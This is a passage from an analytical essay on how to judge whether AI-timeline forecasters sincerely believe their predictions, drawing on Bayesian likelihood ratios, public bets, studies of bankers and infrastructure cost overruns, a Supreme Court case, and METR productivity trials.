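Alexander also objected to the word "scam". He thought Taylor was using words for fraud to describe what he called "honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning". He expected she would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she probably had some bias, as everyone does.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted definition of lying requires that the speaker does not believe the statement and intends someone else to believe it. A founder who tells investors 2028 while expecting 2032 has therefore lied, whether or not the forecast comes true, but an executive who has convinced himself of the 2028 date has not.

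Taylor replied with the example of Bernard Madoff. She wrote that she did not know how far he was conscious of lying, but she knew that he had run a pyramid scheme, and that such schemes work the same way whether or not the person running them is consciously lying. Madoff was a poor example, because he had told a court in 2009 that he knew what he was doing was criminal. Another commenter offered a better one in Charles Ponzi, who started with a plausible idea for making money from price differences and may already have been too committed to back out when he found that it could not work.

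In "Against Lie Inflation", Alexander argued that if "lie" covers unconscious bias, then nearly everyone is a liar and the word conveys little. He added that people will use it unfairly, calling their opponents liars and their friends decent people with ordinary failings, and that someone accused of bias may listen, whereas someone accused of lying will usually get angry. A critic replied that a person's likely anger has no bearing on whether he deceived anyone, and that people can also be unfair in the other direction, since a liar has every reason to describe his lies as honest bias. Alexander answered that the choice of a definition, unlike a question of fact, should depend on its consequences, just as the designer of a programming language should avoid rules that cause programmers to make mistakes.

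Alexander has the better argument about the word, and Taylor's missile-gap example helps show why. She called the gap a lie by the Air Force, but a reader who followed her link found an account of failed intelligence and political manipulation, which did not establish that anyone had knowingly lied. An accusation of lying requires evidence about what people privately believed, and she had evidence only about what they stood to gain. Such an accusation can also draw attention away from a wider problem. As Hoffman argued in *Alarm fatigue vs systematic critique* (2019), accusing a person of blatant lying is a way to catch the occasional bad actor. When motivated reasoning has spread through a whole group, the useful warning is that people are trusting certain unreliable sources.

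### What a motive does to the odds

Taylor's point about Madoff still holds for a listener who only wants to know when AI will arrive. Such a listener doesn't need to know whether the speaker is lying or biased. She needs to know how much more likely the speaker is to say "soon" if AI really is near than if it is not. This number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how to use it:

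odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

Suppose "soon" means within ten years, and the listener starts at even odds. A promoter would say "soon" with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.90 if it were not. His likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06, so the listener should move only from 50% to 51%. A candid expert would say "soon" with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were not. Her likelihood ratio is 4, so the listener should move to 80%.

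| Speaker | Chance of saying "soon" if true | Chance of saying "soon" if false | Listener's estimate after "soon" | Listener's estimate after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| Candid expert | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |
| Promoter who almost never hides good news | 0.999 | 0.90 | 53% | 1% |
| Company that talks most when it is stuck | 0.60 | 0.90 | 40% | 80% |

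Now suppose the listener mistakes the promoter for a candid expert and moves to 80%. Once she learns of his motive, she should go back to 51%. This 29-point drop only corrects her earlier mistake, though it may feel like a discovery that AI is far away. The motive cancels his testimony but gives her no reason to go below the 50% where she started. Alexander made this point to Taylor with the phrase "reversed stupidity is not intelligence", and she agreed that business people being wrong about timelines would not make the opposite view right.

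A forecast that AGI is coming soon counts as evidence against itself only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is false. A company might talk most about AGI when its research has stalled and it needs cash, and say less when the research is going well. If it would say "soon" with probability 0.6 when that is true and 0.9 when it is false, a listener who started at 50% should drop to 40% after hearing it. Anyone who reads a company this way needs evidence that it talks more about AGI when its progress slows. Showing that the company wants money is not enough, because it wants money in both cases.

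People easily slide from giving a forecast no weight to treating it as evidence for the opposite. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a forecast by Thane Ruthenis that the AI companies' timelines have "~nothing to do with what will actually happen", which amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1. Ruthenis also thinks there is probably more time than the companies say, perhaps until well into the 2030s. He may be right, but he needs another reason to think so, since a forecast unconnected with the truth could be too late as easily as too early.

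The same arithmetic applies to surveys of people who share a motive. Ten promoters who had formed their views independently would together move the listener from 50% to 63%, less than one candid expert would. If they had copied one another, they would move her hardly further than one promoter would. If she was right about their motives, the 73% of executives in Taylor's survey were therefore weak evidence that AGI was near and no evidence that it was far away.

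In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, and they can't be worked out from a speaker's motive alone. The stock analysts whom Hong and Kubik studied had good career reasons to be optimistic but also career reasons to be accurate, so their forecasts were not worthless. A listener who thinks a speaker is equally likely to be the promoter or the candid expert should move to 61% on hearing "soon". To do better, she has to find out what the speaker says when the news is bad, for example by looking at the speaker's old forecasts about things that did not happen.

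### Forecasts against the forecaster's interest

The promoter's rarer statement is stronger evidence than his usual one. He says "not soon" with probability 0.05 if AI is near and 0.10 if it is not, so when he says it, the listener should lower the probability that AI is near from 50% to 33%. American federal courts apply a similar idea. They usually exclude second-hand statements, but they may admit one by a person who is unavailable to testify if it was so damaging to that person's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

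Such an admission is strong evidence only when the speaker would hardly ever make it falsely, so it is easy to give it too much weight. The candid expert gives up nothing by saying "not soon", yet she lowers the listener's estimate of the chance that AI is near further than the promoter does, to 20%. The promoter's admission is weaker because he sometimes makes it when AI is near, perhaps to calm a regulator. If he did that only once in a thousand times, the same words would lower the estimate to 1%, although his "soon" would still be nearly worthless.

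It can also be hard to tell which statements are against a speaker's interest. LeCun told the public that truly intelligent machines were far off while he was a leading AI scientist at Facebook, which stood to gain from excitement about AI. A reader of Taylor's essay could take this as an admission against his interest. On Krakovna's account, though, it was the respectable thing for a researcher to say, and it helped protect the field from a backlash. If both accounts are partly true, the statement deserves about as much weight as any other expert's opinion.

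In *On Bounded Distrust*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a reader who understands a source's incentives can learn a lot from it without trusting it to tell the truth. He warns that this skill is often "anti-inductive", meaning roughly that a pattern stops working once people rely on it. For example, if readers reward companies for admissions, the companies will learn to make small ones.

### Bad origins and good arguments

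A forecaster's motive matters much less when readers can check a published argument than when they have only the forecaster's word. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists could test the structure despite its unreliable source, and it explained what they found.

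Philosophers have studied a harder version of this problem, in which people learn something embarrassing about the origin of their own beliefs. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with an easy case. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory is both a cause of his belief and his ground for it, meaning a reason that might justify it. Someone who tells an AI researcher "you just believe AI is near because you work at an AI company" is naming a cause that is not a ground. Her job may well be a cause of her belief, but she may also have good grounds for it, such as test results she has seen at work, so the accuser has to justify the word "just".

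The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed a more troubling case in himself. People who had studied philosophy at Oxford, as he had, tended to accept a distinction between two kinds of truth, while people who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. If he had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected it too, with arguments that seemed just as good. A researcher who could have joined either an AI company or a sceptical university department is in much the same position.

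In "Irrelevant Influences" (2018), Katia Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of that belief, to think they are mistaken. On this view, learning that something irrelevant influenced a belief does not always call for a change, because evidence of influence is not always evidence of error. The debaters whom Schwardmann and colleagues studied could have had evidence of error, because their sides were assigned at random and each side drifted three or four percentage points towards its own case. The right correction was therefore about three or four points, and giving up their opinions altogether would have been an overreaction.

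The company researcher's case is less clear. She knows that her colleagues influence her, but they also show her evidence that outsiders lack, and without random assignment she cannot tell how much of her confidence comes from each. She could look for independent reasons to think that she is mistaken, for example by checking whether her colleagues' past forecasts were too early. If she finds none, Vavova's principle does not require her to adopt the outsiders' date, but it does not justify ignoring them either.

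The dispute over Taylor's essay eventually turned to this kind of checking. In a preliminary document on the technical question, she had written that she was 99% sure that training a human-level AI would take more than 10,000 times as many simulated lifetimes as the program AlphaZero had needed games of Go. One commenter put the chance nearer 50%, with perhaps 5–10% on its taking many fewer lifetimes, and pointed out that she had described the figure in her document as mostly guesswork. Taylor replied that acting strategically in the world over about a month is much harder to learn than playing a single game of Go. Neither of them brought up anyone's funding or reputation. They disagreed about a number, and evidence about how much training AI systems need for harder tasks could eventually show who was closer.

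Motives still help a reader decide what to check. If a company publishes a steep graph, its need for investment is a reason to look for tests it left out and to see whether anyone else has measured the same thing. Taylor was right that people without technical training can do only part of this checking and have to weigh testimony for the rest.

### Constantin's comment six years later

Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and writer who took part in the original discussion, returned to it about six years later. She wrote that she had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact. In her view, AI's boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been directionally correct in 2019, because AI was drastically underrated and had a lot of room to grow. She added that "AGI" may have been the wrong description of what was coming, and that some of the boosters argued badly.

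Her comment is a problem for anyone who used Taylor's essay as a reason to expect slow progress. If most people in 2019 underrated AI, then the combined pressures on opinion had either favoured caution or been too weak to overcome it. That is closer to what Krakovna and Christiano had said. Readers who stopped listening to technology executives would have kept their earlier estimates, but those who moved to later dates because the executives had a motive would have moved in the wrong direction.

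But Constantin was mostly correcting her own view of AI's everyday usefulness, and Taylor had explicitly allowed that AI might change the world within twenty years without being AGI. Being right about the direction also doesn't show that the boosters reasoned well. The promoter in the table says "soon" 95% of the time when AI is near, so he will look prescient if it is, but he would have said almost the same thing if deep learning had stalled in 2020. The executives' ten-year forecast also runs until 2029, and if AGI arrives by then, calling it a lie will look much worse than it did in 2019.

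Enthusiasts can be right that people underrate AI and still name dates that are too early. Taylor graded predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and she marked this false in the sense that mattered. She noted a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect a lot from AI. She wrote that she had herself underestimated the progress of language models, having predicted in 2023 that AI would probably still fail at certain word puzzles that people find easy.

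In 2019, a reader who discounted testimony from people with a stake in AI had little other evidence to use. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, recalls that many people used to dismiss human-level AI within a few decades as armchair speculation, and wanted clear empirical trends before taking it seriously. He thinks this caution may have favoured long timelines ten or even five years ago, but he is no longer sure it does. A reader who ignores everything the companies say about dates can now look at measured trends in what AI systems do, and may still arrive at an early date.

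## Testing whether forecasters believe what they say

Readers can check some measured trends themselves, but for much else they rely on a forecaster's word, so they want to know whether she believes it. Nobody can observe a belief directly, but a forecaster who doesn't believe her own forecast may reveal this by how she spends her own money or by making mistakes that always favor the profitable answer. These tests will not detect a forecaster who has convinced herself of a date that is profitable for her.

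### What bankers did with their own houses

After American house prices collapsed in 2007–2009, many people concluded that Wall Street had seen the crash coming and kept selling bad mortgages anyway. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by examining bankers' own home purchases. A banker who expects a crash may hide it from clients for professional reasons, but she has no reason to buy a bigger house just before it happens.

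The study followed 400 mid-level managers who worked in securitisation, bundling mortgages into securities and trading them. Their names came from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. Cheng and colleagues compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, so if bankers simply spend good bonuses on houses, both the analysts and the securitisation managers should have done so. Public records showed which homes each person bought and sold between 2000 and 2010.

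Managers who foresaw the crash should have sold homes before 2007, or at least stopped buying more, but these managers did neither. In 2005, they bought 12.1 second homes or more expensive replacements per hundred homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. They got rid of only 2.4 homes per hundred, compared with 4.4 and 6.0. Their extra buying was greater in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York. Over the whole period, their housing investments did significantly worse than those of either comparison group.

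This is good evidence against the theory that the typical insider knew. Some may have known, since the study measured averages and later lawsuits uncovered emails in which bankers called the securities garbage. Some managers may also have protected themselves in ways that property records do not show, such as betting against housebuilders' shares, though that is expensive and works imperfectly. The managers seem to have been sincere, but Cheng and colleagues could not determine why they missed the crash. Perhaps nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, or perhaps years of earning bonuses from rising prices had made them too optimistic.

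One could try the same test on AI companies by checking whether employees who publicly expect human-level AI by 2030 save less for retirement than similar engineers elsewhere. But it's unclear which result would show that they believe their forecasts. Someone who expects house prices to crash should avoid buying a house, but someone who expects AI to do all jobs by 2030 might stop saving because she thinks everyone will be rich or dead, or save much more because she thinks she will soon lose her salary.

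### Bets on the end of the world

Bets are a more direct test, since people who bet at odds they do not believe will lose money on average. An ordinary bet on the end of the world does not work, because the winner could not collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity, made a bet that avoids this problem. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* explains that Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and that Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If Yudkowsky is right, he will have been able to spend the $100 before the world ended. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* summarizes the method as the optimist paying the pessimist in advance, and reports a second such bet of $250 against $500.

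The arrangement amounts to a loan that the borrower does not have to repay if the world ends. Whether it is a good deal for him depends on how cheaply he could borrow elsewhere. If *p* is the probability he gives to the world ending by 2030 and *r* is the yearly interest rate he would otherwise pay, after inflation, then over thirteen years he comes out ahead on average when

(1 − *p*) × 200 ÷ (1 + *r*)¹³ < 100

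If Yudkowsky can borrow at 0%, the bet makes sense for him only if *p* is above 50%. At 2%, *p* must be above about 35%, and at 4%, above about 17%. At 5.5%, the bet makes sense even if *p* is zero. Caplan called it "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". Anyone who normally borrows on a credit card could have taken Yudkowsky's side, whatever they believed about AI.

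Caplan had never lost a public bet, and according to the agreed terms, Yudkowsky was also betting to exploit this winning streak and keep the world from ending. That was presumably a joke, but $100 is a small enough sum that a joke could have been a reason to bet. The bet shows that both men were willing to attach their names to their views, but their writing had already shown that.

### The 2022 bet on AI milestones

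One can avoid the problem of collecting by betting on something that would happen well before AI transforms the world. In 2022 a widely read post gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this strongly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, named seven milestones, including:

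- scoring above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions
- scoring above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems
- winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a robot that could reliably do the dishes
- a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of the seven would happen by the start of 2026, or at 3 to 1 that no more than one would happen by the start of 2030. Two people accepted, one for each date.

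Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, and both paid. They conceded before the deadlines because they expected to lose. AI later reached the exam and mathematics milestones, which was more than enough to decide both bets.

Some readers inferred that Barnett and Besiroglu expected AGI within eight years, since they were prepared to bet only on those terms. Barnett replied that he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on tests and AI reshaping the economy. The odds are also weaker evidence of his beliefs than they seem. On the 2030 bet, the two men risked $500 to win $1,500, so it was worth taking if they had more than a 25% chance of winning. Barnett wrote at the time that he would probably lose it. Accepting a bet shows only that a person's probability is on one side of a threshold. To find out how far it is from the threshold, an outsider would have to offer her worse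 and worse odds until she refused.

The person on the other side of the bet needed to be more than 75% confident that at least two milestones would happen by 2030. Commenters objected that someone could sincerely give dangerous AI a 30% chance and still might well decline the bet. Barnett replied that the milestones were far easier to reach than AGI, so a person with that view should have found them very likely. Both points are reasonable, so even a carefully written bet can need a lot of interpretation.

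Barnett was plainly sincere, since he lost his own money in public, but his forecast was less sound. He later wrote that he had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very hard, and that he found many simple exercises when he finally downloaded the problems.

### Why a sincere person may refuse to bet

A forecaster who turns down a bet on transformative AI may do so because she believes her forecast. She cannot spend her winnings if AI kills everyone, and she may hardly notice them if it makes everyone rich. If she thinks a dollar after the event would be worth *v* times as much to her as a dollar without it, she should accept a bet at even odds only if she gives the event a probability above 1 ÷ (1 + *v*). That threshold is 50% if a dollar would keep its full value, 80% if it would be worth a quarter as much, and 91% if it would be worth a tenth as much. She could therefore sincerely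 think AGI is more likely than not by 2030 and still be right to refuse an even-odds bet.

The distortion can also work in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks that AI will replace workers and leave only the owners of capital with an income might value a dollar twice as much after it arrives. She should accept an even-odds bet on its arrival if she thinks the probability is above 33%.

Sceptics do not face this problem, because they would collect their winnings in an ordinary world. One commenter on the 2022 offer complained that people with long timelines could therefore look calm and honest by offering bets that their opponents had good reason to refuse. The commenter also pointed out that the 2030 bet paid a winner only 33% on money locked up for about eight years, less than an index fund would probably earn. So the number of bets each side offers is not a good measure of which side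 is more sincere.

Paying the pessimist in advance, as Caplan did, solves part of the problem, but a person who really expects the world to end will spend the money and may be unable to repay it if the world survives. If the other bettor asks for collateral, the pessimist has to lock up money during the years when she most wants to use it.

A larger bet made in August 2026 shows how far careful terms can help. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which concern whether inflation-adjusted US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. A recovery from a recession does not count, because the economy has to beat its previous peak by 15%. If official statistics ever include AI systems in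 the population, the bettors will still divide output by the number of humans.

At these odds the two sides break even at a probability of 20%. The optimists about growth must think the chance is above 20% if they expect a dollar to keep its value, or above 33% if they expect it to be worth half as much to them in a boom. But one side might believe 25% and the other 15%, while people who saw $300,000 at stake could easily imagine a much deeper disagreement. The bettors have also put no money aside, and rely on one another's honour and reputations.

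Reputation can make a bet a worse test of belief as well as a better one. A founder who needs to raise $50 million might gladly lose a $10,000 bet if the publicity helped her convince investors. An outsider would have to know what else she gains from the bet before treating it as evidence of what she believes.

### Investments, lost salaries and private remarks

People can stake far more on shares than most would risk in a bet. When an investor puts half her savings into companies that make AI chips, she probably expects demand for the chips to grow. But owning the shares gives her a motive to persuade other people of this, because their agreement can raise the price years before AI reaches any milestone. MacAskill's bet gives him no such motive, because persuading newspaper readers that a boom is coming will not make the economy grow by 15%.

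It therefore matters whether a forecaster bought before or after she published her forecast, and whether she can sell. An employee who could sell her shares in an AI company but keeps them for years shows some confidence. A trader may buy the same shares without believing in early AI, because she expects other buyers to get excited and plans to sell to them. Refusing to invest doesn't show disbelief either. Some people who fear AI will not own shares in the companies building it, and some forecasters avoid such shares so that nobody can accuse them of promoting the companies.

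Giving up a salary can be a bigger stake than either. *A bet for Samo Burja* describes its writer's move from a well-paid machine learning job to AI safety work, and counts the lost income as already being a bet. The writer also offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, which makes sense only for someone at least 91% sure. The lost salary shows that the writer took AI seriously, but it is weaker evidence of when they expected AGI. Someone who saw a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within thirty years might make the same choice, and people accept lower pay for work they find interesting. People who have given up the money also have a reason to keep believing it was worth it. Joining an AI company usually involves no such sacrifice, so it is even weaker evidence.

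Private statements are another possible check. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls a confidential talk in 2018 whose speakers took short AI timelines seriously. The speakers asked the audience to keep this secret because they feared public discussion would attract people to AI without convincing them it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of an event years earlier, and the commenter could not name the speakers.

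The commenter wished that people in this position would publish a "hash" of their belief, a string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Nobody can work out the text from a good hash, but if the writer later reveals the text, anyone can confirm that it matches. A forecaster could prove in 2030 what she had written in 2018. She could also cheat by publishing hashes of ten forecasts with different dates and revealing only the most accurate one, so readers would need to know that she had published only one hash.

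### Errors that all point the same way

A forecaster's mistakes may reveal whether she believes her forecasts, even if her private life does not. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) used this idea in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* to accuse a whole profession of lying. They compared the final costs of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels, worth $90 billion in total, with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. The final cost was higher than the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 28%. Overruns averaged 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The estimates had not improved in 70 years.

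Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, and they should shrink as people gain experience and develop better methods. The mistakes in these projects did neither. Flyvbjerg and colleagues considered whether the forecasters were simply optimists, but decided that no profession could stay so optimistic for 70 years without noticing. A low estimate helps get a project approved, and the penalties for making one are usually slight. They concluded that lying was the best explanation, but said they had not conclusively proved it.

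Their most direct evidence of lying came from interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs. American planners, engineers and economists told him that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts for a local politician. These confessions show that some forecasters lied, but Wachs had studied only a few projects. The claim that forecasters lied about other projects depends on the pattern of errors, and honest forecasters could produce much of that pattern in at least three ways.

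Selection is one way that honest estimates can lead to cost overruns. Suppose a hundred possible railways would each cost $100 million. Honest engineers estimate the costs with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $20 million. The government builds only the railways with estimates below $90 million. About 31 qualify, and their average estimate is about $77 million. All of them overrun, and together they cost about 30% more than planned, although nobody lied and the hundred estimates were right on average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues could measure final costs only for completed projects. Experience would not remove this bias unless the engineers or the government deliberately corrected for it.

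Honest forecasters may also be giving the most likely outcome rather than the average one. A project can overrun by 200% but cannot come in 200% under budget, so its most likely cost is usually lower than its average cost. Similarly, the most likely date for an AI milestone is usually earlier than the average date. In the invented forecast near the beginning of this report, 2027 was the most likely year but had only a 15% chance. A forecaster who announced "2027" would be too early 85% of the time, almost the same rate of one-sided error as in the transport projects.

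Sincere optimism is also harder to rule out than Flyvbjerg and colleagues thought. Large projects take many years, and the people who made an estimate may have retired by the time the project overruns. Strong incentives to lie can also make people believe their own side, as the experiments on debaters found. Flyvbjerg and colleagues assumed without proving it that optimism that follows incentives is deliberate deception.

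They did show that the estimates were unsound. Forecasters cannot know which geological or safety problem will affect a particular tunnel, but they can see from earlier tunnels how much such problems usually add. A legislator can add that amount to the next estimate without knowing who was lying.

The same test is harder to apply to AI timelines. Until AI reaches a milestone, a forecast can fail only by its date passing, so every visible error is too early. Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 has failed, but nobody can yet show that a professor who expects it in 2070 is wrong. For milestones that AI has already reached, errors in both directions are visible, and Barnett and Besiroglu's forecasts were too late. There are also far fewer independent errors to count. The 258 projects were largely separate, whereas a thousand forecasts of AGI by 2025 all failed for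 the same reason.

### When honest reasoning looks motivated

Outsiders might not be able to tell whether a forecaster is reasoning honestly, even if they could see exactly what she believes and how new evidence changes her mind. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this argument in 2019 about climate change. Researchers had often found that people on different political sides draw different conclusions from the same information, and had taken this as a sign of motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath pointed out that people who care only about accuracy will do the same if they start with different beliefs, including beliefs about which sources to trust.

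Two people might each give human-level AI by 2035 a 50% chance before a company announces that its new model has passed a difficult test. One thinks such tests are reliable and that the result is four times as likely if human-level AI will arrive by 2035 than if it won't, so she moves to 80%. The other thinks companies train their models to pass tests, so he considers the result only 1.1 times as likely and moves to 52%. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, though an observer might say that she is swept up in hype or that he cannot face the facts.

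He might distrust the tests because he has seen companies cheat or because he dislikes their conclusions. Either explanation leaves open how he formed his opinion of companies.

It seems more promising to look for a double standard. A sceptic who dismisses a test when AI passes it but quotes the same test when AI fails looks biased. This is not conclusive, because people with firm beliefs should examine surprising results more closely. Someone whose garden thermometer reads 16°C will believe it, but if it reads 60°C she will check whether it is broken. A sceptic who is confident that AI is far off can honestly treat an impressive score the same way. He goes wrong if he keeps finding that the test is sound and keeps rejecting the score.

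Experimenters can avoid the problem by assigning motives at random, as in the debating tournaments, but nobody can do that to AI forecasters. An outsider can still ask them to say in advance which results would change their minds and by how much. This stops them from deciding how much to trust a test after seeing whether they like the result, though it doesn't reveal why they trust it.

### What a court asks about an opinion

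American courts face similar questions when investors say a company misled them with an opinion. In 2015 the Supreme Court decided a case about Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes. When selling shares, Omnicare had said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares argued that the statement had been false, whether or not Omnicare believed it.

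The Court disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a company that says it believes something it does not believe has misstated a fact about itself. A statement of opinion can also contain a claim of fact. Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its televisions have the best picture because it uses a technology no competitor has. If a competitor does have that technology, the company has said something false, even if it sincerely believes its picture is the best.

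The Court also held that a company can mislead people with a sincere opinion by leaving out facts about its basis. Investors who read in an official document that a company believes its conduct is lawful will assume that it has looked into the matter. If the company never asked a lawyer, or knew that the government took the opposite view, it may have misled them. It does not have to mention every doubt, such as, in Kagan's example, a junior lawyer's disagreement with six senior colleagues. Investors who sue must point to particular facts that the company left out, and cannot just assert that its opinion had no basis.

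Suppose an AI company stated in such a document that it believed it would build AGI by 2028. Missing that date would not by itself make the company liable, but it might be liable if its leaders privately expected 2035, if it falsely claimed that a model had already done some task, or if nobody at the company had made a forecast. Remarks in an interview are different because people do not expect the same care from them.

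The Channel Tunnel is a good test of the distinction, although American law did not govern it. In 1987 Eurotunnel's directors told investors that they had consulted the firm supervising the project and thought 10% a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the tunnel ended up costing about twice the forecast. Under the Court's reasoning, the overrun alone would not show that the directors had misled anyone. An investor would want to know whether they believed the 10%, and what the firm had told them about overruns on other large tunnels. Readers of AI forecasts can ask the same questions, but unlike a court, they can't make a company hand over its emails or its directors testify, so they usually have to rely on what the forecaster volunteers.

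### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

People can be sincere and still be wrong, even about their own daily work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether AI was allowed for each task, so nobody could save the easy tasks for AI. The programmers earned $150 an hour either way, recorded their screens for most of the work, and reported their time.

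For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After the study they believed they had needed about 80, but they had actually needed 119. Experts in economics and machine learning did even worse, predicting 61 and 62 minutes. The programmers had no obvious reason to lie and had just done the work themselves, yet they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

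The trial was small, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other programmers or to later AI. The projects were large and mature, with strict standards, and the programmers already knew them extremely well.

The finding about speed soon went out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which had begun the previous August with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time, and the newcomers took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. But the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without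 it. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only weak evidence of how much more.

The finding about self-knowledge has held up better. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI had made her three times as fast, but her work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was asked. Both can be true, because a researcher may spend an hour using AI to build an elaborate display of her data that wouldn't have been worth making without it. Some of the largest claims look doubtful, though. Seven people said in at least two answers that their work was ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

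METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They knew about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected for the illusion, or overcorrected.

Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work can affect timeline forecasts, because forecasters want to know how much AI is accelerating AI research. An engineer who honestly says she works three times as fast can lead an honest forecaster to a date that is too early. Access to a company's internal evidence only partly solves this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence that the public has not seen, but reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain.

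## Checking the reasoning behind a forecast

The programmers in METR's first trial were wrong about their own speed, which the researchers found out by timing them. No one can yet check a forecast for 2035 against the outcome, so a reader who wants to know whether a sincere forecast is also sound has to look at how the forecaster reached it. This is called process evaluation. Outcome evaluation, which judges forecasters by how accurate their forecasts proved, has to wait until the milestone arrives.

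Other fields have had to judge reasoning before the results were in. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser wrote a guide to "reasoning transparency" for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. It advises writers to open with a summary that links to the details, identify which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. As an example, Muehlhauser quotes cost estimates from one of his own reports, where he said they came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. In a report on consciousness, he listed four assumptions he had held before he started, and said he had finished more convinced of them, possibly because of confirmation bias. Forecasters who follow this advice may still be guessing, but they make it clear to readers when they are.

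American intelligence agencies adopted written standards for analysis in 2007, after failing to stop the attacks of 11 September 2001 and wrongly reporting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), governs how analysts write reports and how others evaluate them. ODNI summarises it as requiring analysis to be objective, timely, independent of politics and based on all available sources, and to meet nine standards of "tradecraft". Among other things, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain how uncertain their judgments are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgments.

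For timeline forecasts, this advice comes down to about seven checks.

| What to check | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|
| Could strangers agree on whether the milestone had arrived? | The forecaster can move the target later |
| Does she state her inputs and where they came from? | Guesses look like measurements |
| Does the date survive reasonable changes of assumption? | One arbitrary choice produces the result |
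| Does the text match the code? | Readers trust a calculation that nobody ran |
| Does she answer the strongest case against her? | She has filtered the evidence |
| Does she record disagreement among her colleagues? | One person's view looks like a consensus |
| Does she say what would change her mind? | No evidence could move her |

Recorded dissent can be important because it shows readers how much experts disagree. In October 2002, the classified American estimate on Iraq included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. The public version did not name the agencies that disagreed, so outsiders could not tell how much expert opposition there was.

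### The model behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published a timelines model with its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. The model is a good test of these checks because the group released the code and a critic examined it closely.

The model does well on the first check. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predict when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. A company with this AI could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent would finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer.

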